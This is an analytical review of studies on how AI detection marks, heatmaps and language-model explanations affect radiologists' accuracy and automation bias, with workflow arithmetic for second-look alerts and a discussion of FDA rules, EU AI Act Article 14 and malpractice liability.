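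The measure cannot distinguish unthinking agreement from efficient checking. If a box leads a physician straight to a broken rib and she confirms it in a few seconds, her score would be high even though she verified the advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians were misled about equally often with boxes and with example images, but they spent an average of 19.6 seconds with boxes and 23.5 seconds with example images. The shorter time alone would raise the score for boxes, and a box takes less time to inspect than a second X-ray. The boxes evidently made decisions faster, including bad ones, but the higher score is weaker evidence that they made physicians more trusting.

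The physicians were about equally confident in their diagnoses with either kind of explanation. Asking users how an explanation affects them would therefore not have revealed the difference in accuracy when the advice was correct.

### An experiment in which boxes seemed to help

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found that radiologists made fewer errors after wrong advice when the AI drew boxes on the X-rays. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers made up the AI's results, which labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal". The labels were wrong for four X-rays with cancer and eight without.

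The radiologists read without AI in the first session. In the next two, they saw only the AI's labels. They were told in one of these sessions that the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, and in the other that it would delete the result. In the last session, they were again told that the result would be kept, and a box outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled abnormal. The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong labels.

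| Session | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label kept on file, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

With boxes, the share of cancers missed after a wrong "normal" label fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04). However, the analysis included only five radiologists, because a sixth had partly seen through the cover story. Each read four cancers, making 20 readings in total, so the improvement amounts to two or three readings.

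None of those four cancers had a box, because the AI had labelled them normal and boxes appeared only on X-rays labelled abnormal. The radiologists therefore cannot have caught these mistakes by inspecting a highlighted region. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays reduced mental effort, which left more attention for the ones without boxes. This is plausible, but practice may also have helped, since the session with boxes always came last, after each radiologist had read the same X-rays three times. They probably did not remember individual X-rays, because the sessions were almost four months apart on average.

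The eight false alarms are a better test of whether radiologists can use a box to check the AI, because each had a box around tissue without cancer. In these cases, the error rate fell only from 86.0% to 80.5%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Telling radiologists that the hospital would delete the AI's result brought the same reduction without any box.

Radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the AI's label would stay on file than when they believed it would be deleted (p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to disagree with the AI when there is a record of the disagreement. This complicates Dratsch's suggestion about accountability, because a hospital that records the AI's answer to make its radiologists accountable could make them more likely to follow it.

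Correct labels improved the radiologists' accuracy, and boxes helped them detect more of the cancers that the AI had correctly labelled abnormal. As in the Johns Hopkins experiment, boxes helped most clearly when the AI was right.

### Explanations that exposed a biased model

Even an explanation that exposes a flaw may not help the reader. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

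Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with image-based explanations.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

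The changes are relative to a baseline of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, the explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost (range −2.7 to 7.2). They may have done nothing or prevented more than half of the loss, but they are unlikely to have prevented all of it.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the explanations showed the biased models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians had a good chance of noticing this shortcut, since the explanations marked it on the scan they were reading. But a coloured area can show only that the bones influenced the answer. The clinician still has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, decide that this makes the prediction unreliable, and diagnose the patient without it.

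These clinicians were not radiologists, and radiologists might have found it stranger than they did to see a highlight over bone. The clinicians also saw the biased model's predictions for only three patients, far fewer than an auditor would review.

### When the explanation and the answer differ in quality

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) separated the quality of the explanation from the quality of the advice. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays with a finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia, and decided whether the finding was present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

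Each participant saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The written explanations described the evidence in the style of a radiology report. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, regardless of whether the AI's suggestion was right. Kayser and colleagues named the four possible combinations as follows.

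| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highly rated explanation | Convincing | Misleading |
| Poorly rated explanation | Confusing | Revealing |

Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. In those cases, participants who saw both the map and the text were more accurate than those who saw neither. The paper reports this gain as 4.3 percentage points in one place and 6.3 in another. When the quality did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 points with maps and text, although the second drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

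This is evidence that some readers can use a bad map to recognise a wrong answer. But a doctor doesn't know which of the four combinations she is looking at. A strange map might reveal an error or be a bad map of a correct answer, and a sensible map might support a correct answer or make a wrong one more persuasive.

Whether explanations help on average depends on how often their quality matches that of the advice. Let m be the share of cases in which it does, G the gain in those cases and L the loss in the others. As with detection marks, the gains outweigh the losses only if

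m > L / (G + L)

For maps with text, L is 3.9, so the qualities must match in at least 48% of cases if G is 4.3, or 38% if G is 6.3. For maps alone, L is 4.9. The paper's comparisons imply a G of about 1.8, because matching maps with text beat no explanation by 6.3 points and maps alone by 4.5. The qualities would therefore need to match in at least 73% of cases. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that using maps alone leaves little room for mismatches.

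Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly maps concentrated on the chest and found little sign that wrong answers usually came with visibly bad maps. Kayser and colleagues chose their cases so that explanations of every quality were well represented, so the share of wrong answers with bad explanations may be different in a commercial product. Across all their cases, none of the displays significantly changed overall accuracy.

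Written explanations were the most persuasive and the least safe. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Compared with no explanation, misleading text made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion.

Participants nevertheless preferred the text explanations. They ranked maps last on average, below having no explanation, and thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same model made all the suggestions. This lower opinion may partly explain why they accepted fewer wrong answers with maps. But general distrust can also lead readers to reject correct advice. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points less accurate with maps than with text.

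### Written reasoning from language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

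Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The list raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over working alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, the model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right on 80% of cases in that format, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. Radiologists could therefore have improved simply by following better advice. Step-by-step reasoning was still associated with better performance after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. When the researchers kept only cases on which the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats, they found no significant effect. But this also removed the cases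 in which the format most affected the model's answers, so neither analysis settles whether step-by-step explanations themselves helped radiologists.

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists' answers matched the model's about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of readings) as with the plain diagnosis (30.6%). This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct errors, at least in comparison with a plain answer.

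With the list, the figure was 80.0%. Spitzer and colleagues think that a list of five possible diagnoses may seem complete to radiologists, so they stop considering others. The three figures come from different cases, though, because the model made different mistakes in each format. It was wrong on only four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the plain diagnosis and seven with the list. Radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided also count as having followed the advice.

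AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, that measured the effect of better reasoning more directly. Ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with help from either GPT-5, which got 76% right, or the older GPT-4o, which got 27% right. The researchers scored the quality of the models' reasons.

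Better reasons from the model made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model suggested a synovial sarcoma and gave reasons that scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, three of the five readers first chose the wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one after seeing a correct suggestion with excellent reasons.

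Whether better reasons help on balance depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose readers would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. With the odds ratios above, better reasons would lower the first rate to about 16% and raise the second to about 42%. If 76 of the model's 100 suggestions are correct, readers would reject about three fewer correct suggestions and accept about three more wrong ones. If only 27 are correct, they would reject about one fewer correct suggestion and accept about nine more wrong ones.

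The 76% figure also needs context because GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o received the images themselves. Radiologists had therefore already done much of the work of reading the images for GPT-5, the more accurate of the two. Expertise protected readers from wrong suggestions in this study (odds ratio 0.54), as it did in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

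### The verification argument

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that results like these occur because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

The paper's main example is a maze in which an AI says there is a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, then accept the answer if the path is valid or search for one if it isn't. Together, the person and the AI can be more accurate than either alone, even when the AI is often wrong.

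If she could verify every answer perfectly, the accuracy of the pair would be

accuracy of the AI + (1 − accuracy of the AI) × accuracy of the person on the remaining cases

If a person could perfectly verify an AI's answers, wrong answers could do no harm, because the person would discard them. With an AI that is right on 70% of cases and a person who is right on 80% of the rest, the pair would be right on 94%. If the AI were right on only 10%, the pair would still be right on 82%.

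Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer but don't show that the answer is correct. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations rarely expose errors in practice. The AI may be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, so the explanation raises no suspicion. It may also be right for a bad reason, and a reader who notices this may reject a correct answer. Even a reader who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem herself. Fok and Weld do accept that a map highlighting an artefact outside the lung on a CT scan should raise concern.

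Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five that they classed as allowing verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit, and in the remaining three, the AI's answers and confidence scores gave the same benefit without explanations. Two of the comparisons used attribution maps on image classification, and neither showed a benefit. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and could see the results when they did so. None of the comparisons involved radiology.

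### How well the argument fits radiology

Correct marks on visible abnormalities fit the argument well. When a box surrounds a real rib fracture, the physician can look there and see the break. Marks may have helped readers in Gaube and colleagues' brain-scan trial in the same way. Fok and Weld point out that for a single decision, an explanation that is unfaithful to the model is good enough if it lets the person verify the answer. A detection mark that doesn't show how the model reached its answer could therefore be more useful to a radiologist than a perfectly faithful heatmap.

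A box around healthy tissue should be as easy to check as a box around a fracture, yet physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment accepted most of the wrong advice, and boxes barely reduced false alarms in Bernstein and colleagues' study. One reason may be that a shadow on an X-ray is much harder to check than a path through a maze, where anyone can see a line cross a wall. A mark helps a radiologist find the shadow but doesn't make it easier to judge what the shadow is, which is where decision errors happen.

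An explanation can also help a radiologist reject a false finding without showing whether the AI missed something. Just as an invalid path through a maze doesn't prove that no valid path exists, a box around a false finding doesn't prove that the rest of the lung is clear. When the AI finds nothing, the radiologist has no mark to check, as with the missed cancers in the studies by Bernstein et al. and Taib et al.

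The explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' study could expose the model's bad reasoning but did not help with the diagnosis. A clinician who notices that the model relied on bone density still has to work out what is wrong with the patient. The results for the revealing explanations in Kayser and colleagues' experiment are more encouraging than we would expect from the argument, because participants sometimes used a poor explanation to spot an error. The misleading explanations in that experiment match Fok and Weld's description of an answer that is wrong for a sensible reason.

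Wrong advice is harder to detect when the explanation comes from a language model. The explanation for the wrong sarcoma diagnosis described a well-defined nodule that spanned the pleura and the space between the ribs, with strong, uneven enhancement on CT. A reader could confirm each of those features on the scan, but the diagnosis would still be wrong, because a different tumour can have the same features. To verify the diagnosis, the reader would need to know which features distinguish the two tumours.

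In Fok and Weld's example, an AI claims that one of three exits is the closest. Showing only the path to that exit doesn't help a person much, because they can't compare it with the others. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would help. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study, however, followed wrong advice most often when they saw a list of five diagnoses with reasons, even though such a list seems to offer a similar comparison. A person can measure the paths to see which is shortest, but a radiologist has to take the ranking of the diagnoses largely on trust unless she already knows how to tell them apart.

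Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance on AI by its outcome and judging it by what the person could have expected. A physician who believes that the AI is usually more accurate than she is acts reasonably if she accepts its answer when she is unsure, even if that answer turns out to be wrong. But she can't catch individual errors by considering only the AI's average accuracy; she also needs information about the particular case.

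Readers' accounts suggest that they sometimes check the AI's advice and sometimes defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave their reasons for changing their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they were about as likely to say the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked as to say they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

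Even if readers check the image and classify it correctly, they may still follow wrong AI advice when deciding how to manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which residents read breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. Residents chose the wrong category but the correct management in 4.3% of evaluations.

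## When to show a region, and which signal should trigger a second look

A hospital that buys AI software usually can't change the model, but it may be able to choose when radiologists see the highlighted regions. The regions can appear from the start, after the radiologist records a first opinion, only when the radiologist and the AI disagree, or after the report has gone out. The timing affects which errors the regions can help correct and how much extra reading radiologists have to do.

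### Regions shown from the start

With concurrent reading, a region can draw a radiologist's attention to a finding that she would have skipped or looked at too briefly. Concurrent reading should be the fastest arrangement because she reads each scan only once, but she also has to check every region. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of RSNA, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are false.

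The main danger is that the AI misses a finding. The radiologist has no unaided opinion to fall back on, and an unmarked scan may reassure her, as may have happened with the unmarked cancers in Taib and colleagues' study. If she misses a nodule that the software left unmarked, nobody can tell afterwards whether the missing mark contributed, because the hospital has no record of what she would have thought alone.

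### Regions shown after a first opinion

In this arrangement, the radiologist reads the scan alone, records her findings, looks at the AI's regions and then decides whether to change anything. The regions can still alert her to something she missed. A hospital can also let her add findings at this stage but forbid her to withdraw one just because the software did not mark it. Missing marks then can't lead her to drop a lesion she has already recorded, which removes much of the loss in the break-even condition for marks. But she also keeps some false findings that she might have withdrawn because the AI did not mark them.

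This rule protects only what the radiologist found in her first search, and she may search less carefully if she knows help is coming. This may have happened in the 2004 mammography experiment, where readers were told to study the films before looking at the software's output.

*Rams, hounds and white boxes* (Cabitza et al., 2023) compared recording an opinion before seeing the AI's answer with seeing the answer first, using 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans and 44 clinicians reading heart traces. Readers were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first. One possible reason is that people defend an opinion once they have recorded it, which makes them less accurate when the AI is right but protects them when it is wrong. The better order therefore depends partly on how accurate the AI is compared with its readers.

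The second stage also takes time. If it adds ten seconds per X-ray, a radiologist who reads 100 a day spends about 17 more minutes on them.

### Regions shown only on disagreement

Software can compare the radiologist's recorded opinion with the AI's output and show a region only if they differ. When the AI flags a finding she didn't report, the region shows her where to look again. If she reports a finding the AI didn't flag, the software has no region to highlight and can only alert her to the disagreement. That alert may lead her to drop the finding, whether or not it is real.

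This arrangement saves the radiologist from checking regions that match her own findings, but it can't catch an error that she and the AI both make. When no alert appears, she also knows that the AI agreed with her, and over time she might read faster because she expects an alert to catch her mistakes.

The best real-world measurement comes from Germany's PRAIM study, in which about one alert in 20 concerned a woman with breast cancer. An alert can also determine which normal readings a second radiologist should check. Murphy's *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* describes a retrospective test of this on 55,589 mammograms from the French screening programme, where a second radiologist rereads mammograms that the first judged negative. The AI rated 76.6% of the mammograms as low risk. The 183 additional recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, only one of which was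 in the low-risk group.

Murphy attributes the additional recalls to the AI. But one of the cancers was in the group the AI rated low-risk, so the recalls probably came from the second radiologists. If so, rereading found one cancer for roughly every 4,600 mammograms. Rereading only the 23.3% with higher ratings would have found 11 cancers, or one for about every 1,200 mammograms, without the need for highlighted regions.

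A Norwegian proposal would send only the mammograms that AI rates high-risk to radiologists. In a retrospective study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, discussed by Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In a programme where two radiologists read every mammogram, dropping the second reader would only halve the work. A 70% cut therefore means that no radiologist would check many of the low-risk mammograms for cancers the AI missed.

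### Review after the report is signed

Retrospective review compares the AI's output with the signed report, as ChestEye Quality did in Topff and colleagues' study. It can't influence the first reading unless radiologists read less carefully because they know a review will follow. It also produces a count of missed findings, which a hospital can use for teaching or to judge whether the software is worth having.

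The reviewer in that study needed little time, less than nine minutes for each confirmed miss. But at about three seconds per flag, the reviewer may have dismissed some real misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists then had to confirm the rest.

The other drawback is delay. A lung nodule found a few days late may still be treatable, but a patient with a missed pneumothorax may already have gone home. Running the comparison sooner shortens the delay but makes it more like an alert on disagreement.

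### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose radiologists have read 1,000 scans and missed a finding on 10 of them. An alert that fires on 60% of those 10 scans and 10% of the other 990 would trigger 105 second looks. Only 6 of them, about one in 18, would be useful, and four missed findings would remain.

That is still much better than chance, since rereading 105 scans at random would cover about one missed finding. Let m be the share of scans with a missed finding, s the share of those that trigger the alert, and f the share of the other scans that trigger it. Then

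share of second looks that are useful = m × s / (m × s + (1 − m) × f)

Because m is small, most second looks come from false alerts. Raising s from 60% to 80% would make one in 13 second looks useful. Halving f to 5% would make one in nine useful and cut the number of second looks to about 56.

A radiologist can take a second look at a correctly flagged scan and still miss the finding. If the radiologist recognises four of the six missed findings and wrongly adds a finding on three of the 99 other flagged scans, four patients benefit and three have unnecessary follow-up. If each second look takes one minute, the radiologist spends about 26 minutes per correction.

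If a highlighted region is in the right place, it could shorten each look and make the finding easier to recognise. At the best hit rate in Chapagai and colleagues' tests, a map would direct the radiologist to the right spot on three or four of the six scans and to the wrong spot on the others.

Even when software is accurate, most of its flags can be wrong if the condition is rare. FDA (2025) cleared Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage to flag CT scans that may show an incidental pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs found on a scan taken for another reason. In a test on 498 scans, sensitivity was 91.7% and specificity was 91.4%. According to the clearance document, 22.2% of flags are correct. About half of the test scans had a clot, so this figure must be based on a much lower rate, and a rate of 2.6% would produce it. At that rate, 26 of every 1,000 scans would have a clot, and the software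 would flag 24 of those and 84 scans without one.

Suppose a hospital used the same flags for second looks, which is not what the FDA cleared them for, and radiologists had already found 20 of the 26 clots. Even if the software detected the six missed clots at the same rate as the rest, only about one second look in 16 would find one. At the product's strictest setting, which has a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.1%, the software would still flag about five of the six missed clots, and one second look in eight would find one.

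### Uncertainty as a trigger

Some software estimates how reliable the AI's answer is in each case. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes two common methods. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same scan through the model many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and measures how much the answers vary. A deep ensemble compares the answers of several separately trained models.

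Suppose five models give one scan scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.59, and another scan 0.95, 0.90, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.15. Both sets average 0.60, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for the first scan and 0.37 for the second. A hospital could send the second scan for closer review because the models disagree, which the average alone would hide.

A third set of scores could be close together and still wrong. Models trained on the same X-rays may all have learned to detect chest tubes, and would then agree on a false pneumothorax. The review also warns that an AI system can't determine whether its uncertainty estimates are still reliable in an unfamiliar setting. These methods also have to improve on the model's plain probability, which was hard to do in Bernhardt's comparison.

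At the RSNA conference in December 2026, a group including Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital presented a framework that uses the AI's uncertainty to guide how radiologists read mammograms. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes how the framework sorts the AI's predictions into three zones. Predictions that seem reliable go into a rule-in zone if positive and a rule-out zone if negative. The third zone holds all other predictions, for which the framework suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

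| Reading condition | Sensitivity | Negative readings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with the three zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

These are large gains, although the article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%. But the test set must have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, because a third of the mammograms that readers judged negative without AI showed cancer. In ordinary screening, nearly every negative reading is correct. The three sensitivities equal 37, 44 and 57 out of 60, so they may rest on as few as 60 readings of mammograms with cancer. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between the conditions, so readers may have become more willing to recall women, with a loss of specificity too small for the study to detect. Bahl calls for larger reader studies and validation in diverse screening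 populations.

The framework would be weakest when the AI confidently misses a cancer, because the mammogram would then fall in the rule-out zone, where a radiologist has the least reason to look again. A larger study should therefore report how many cancers end up in that zone and how many of them radiologists still find.

Uncertainty can also determine who reads a scan. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study of 41,469 screening mammograms. The AI alone decided whether to recall a woman when its prediction was confident, and two radiologists read the mammogram when it was not. The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the AI's decision.

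### Disagreement among models

A hospital with two AI products could trigger second looks in several ways. Suppose each product performs like the alert in the 1,000-scan example, and their errors are independent.

| When the alert fires | Second looks | Useful | One useful look in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product, used alone, reports an extra finding | 105 | 6.0 | 18 |
| Both products report it | 14 | 3.6 | 4 |
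| At least one product reports it | 197 | 8.4 | 23 |
| Exactly one product reports it | 183 | 4.8 | 38 |

Disagreement between the products is the worst trigger in the table, though it is still better than rereading scans at random. It finds scans where at least one AI is wrong, but a second look is meant to find scans where the radiologist is wrong. If the products agree with each other and contradict her report, that is much stronger evidence of a miss, but this trigger leaves most missed findings undetected.

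Two real products are unlikely to make independent errors. If both make a false call on the same blood vessels, requiring them to agree will remove fewer false alerts than the table suggests. If both overlook the same faint nodules, adding the second product will also catch fewer of the first one's misses than the table suggests.

### The reader's own gaze

A trigger based on the radiologist's gaze can work even when the AI has missed the finding. In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tested feedback that let radiologists reconsider spots they had looked at for a long time but not reported.

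Prompting a second look at regions the radiologist viewed for longer than a set time can help only with decision errors. Based on the share of misses due to these errors in Brunyé, Drew and colleagues' review, it could recover at most four or five of every ten missed nodules. Lowering the time threshold to include recognition errors would also flag many healthy spots that the radiologist had only glanced at.

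For search errors, software could instead show the radiologist which areas she has or hasn't examined. Simple feedback of this kind did not help in Drew and Williams's experiments. It might fail in radiology because readers look directly at so little of the image. In Gommers and colleagues' study, highlighting every unexamined area would have covered most of the breast.

Gaze would be more informative combined with a detection model. The software could outline a nodule the radiologist never looked at, but give more detail about one she had studied and dismissed. It could also hide marks on spots she has examined and reported, leaving fewer regions to check.

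Newer work such as GazeX trains a model on recorded gaze, so it is closer to an AI second reader than to feedback on a radiologist's own search. Monitoring that search requires an eye tracker at each workstation, and radiologists would probably want to know who else could see the recordings.

### Designs that slow acceptance

Cabitza and colleagues have also proposed frictional designs, which deliberately put a small obstacle between the AI's answer and the reader's decision. The software might hide the answer until the reader commits to her own, or make her give a reason before she accepts it. Their 2025 paper *From Oracular to Judicial* develops a related idea, contrasting explanations, in which the AI presents arguments for competing diagnoses and leaves the reader to judge between them.

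A radiology display could show evidence for and against a pneumothorax side by side, using Grad-CAM with reversed gradients to map the evidence against. But both maps would have to be faithful to the model, and the radiologist would have to interpret two vague highlights instead of one.

The evidence for friction is encouraging but limited, and it rests partly on the two studies with positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or clinical concepts are more clearly linked to less automation bias than attribution maps are. However, the lists of diagnoses in Spitzer and colleagues' study suggest that showing several options is not a safeguard by itself.

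Friction also takes time on every case where the AI is right. If the AI is right on 90 scans in 100, a reader who has to justify each acceptance must do so for 90 correct answers to be more careful about ten wrong ones. She may also reject more good advice, which was the more damaging mistake in the brain-scan trial by Gaube and colleagues. A hospital could reduce both problems by adding friction only when the AI's answer is uncertain, but this would leave the AI's confident errors unchecked.

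### American rules on marks and previews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that marks a region separately from software that only moves a scan up the reading list. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) defines detection software as software that directs the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may show an abnormality. Triage software may provide only triage and notification from its image analysis, according to FDA's *Product Classification*. It also does not mark or highlight a location in the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue, according to the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw.

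The limits on triage software also apply to its previews. When BriefCase-Triage flags a scan, the clinician sees a compressed, low-quality greyscale image with no marks and the caption "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only", and must then open the full scan. A vendor therefore can't rely on a triage clearance if it wants its software to show a radiologist where a missed clot is.

Without a mark, the radiologist has to search the whole scan, which may prevent some of the narrowing of attention that marks can cause. But a flag still tells her that the AI suspects something, and a missing flag can reassure her. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter about software that flags blocked brain arteries, the FDA warned that a scan without a flag may still show a blockage. The agency had information suggesting that some providers did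 not know the software was only meant for prioritising scans.

In April 2026, the FDA rejected an argument close to the idea that radiologists can check AI by looking at its output. The company Harrison.ai had petitioned the agency to exempt several types of radiology software from premarket review under certain conditions. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the company argued that users readily detect changes that affect safety and effectiveness by examining the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that the software's output may lead to a misdiagnosis before the true diagnosis is known. It noted that a physician can't definitively tell a true positive from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy.

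### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on the output too much, called "automation bias" in the official text of the European Commission's *Article 14*. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or override it.

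The article does not require a heatmap, prescribe a reading order or limit how often readers may follow wrong advice. A vendor could try to satisfy the awareness requirement with a warning and training, even though wrong advice has misled physicians who had AI training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes whether a hospital shows readers the AI output as they read or has them record their own opinion first.

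An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, as *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* explains. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also gives August 2028. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the European Commission to limit several of the requirements, including those in Article 14, where medical device law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027.

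A separate revision of medical device law could change the legal position again. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the Commission's proposal would make device rules the primary framework for these products. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026).

### Liability and AI results on record

A saved AI result can become evidence against a radiologist who disagreed with it. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed when the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

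Reading order changed these judgments in a later experiment. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a case in which a radiologist rejected a correct AI flag and missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, 106 of 142 mock jurors (75%) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then again with the AI's result. The patient's injury and the AI's result were the same in both versions.

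Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes practices longer but reduces liability when the radiologist misses something. The jurors responded to short written descriptions, without lawyers or deliberation, so actual verdicts could differ. In both experiments the radiologist had missed a finding, so the results don't show how jurors would treat one who followed a false flag and ordered an unnecessary biopsy.

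That gap matters because fear of blame could make radiologists more likely to accept flags, as it may have done in Bernstein and colleagues' earlier chest X-ray experiment. Deleting the results might reduce this pressure, but then the hospital couldn't compare AI output with signed reports or find out whether its alerts work.

Keeping error rates alongside the results may be a better answer. In the 2025 experiment, telling people that half of the AI's flags were false reduced the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed from 72.9% to 48.8%. For the missed cancer, the share fell less, from 78.7% to 73.1%, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Second-look alerts could easily be false much more than half the time. In the example of 1,000 scans, 94% of the alerts were false, so a radiologist who dismissed one would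 usually have been right.
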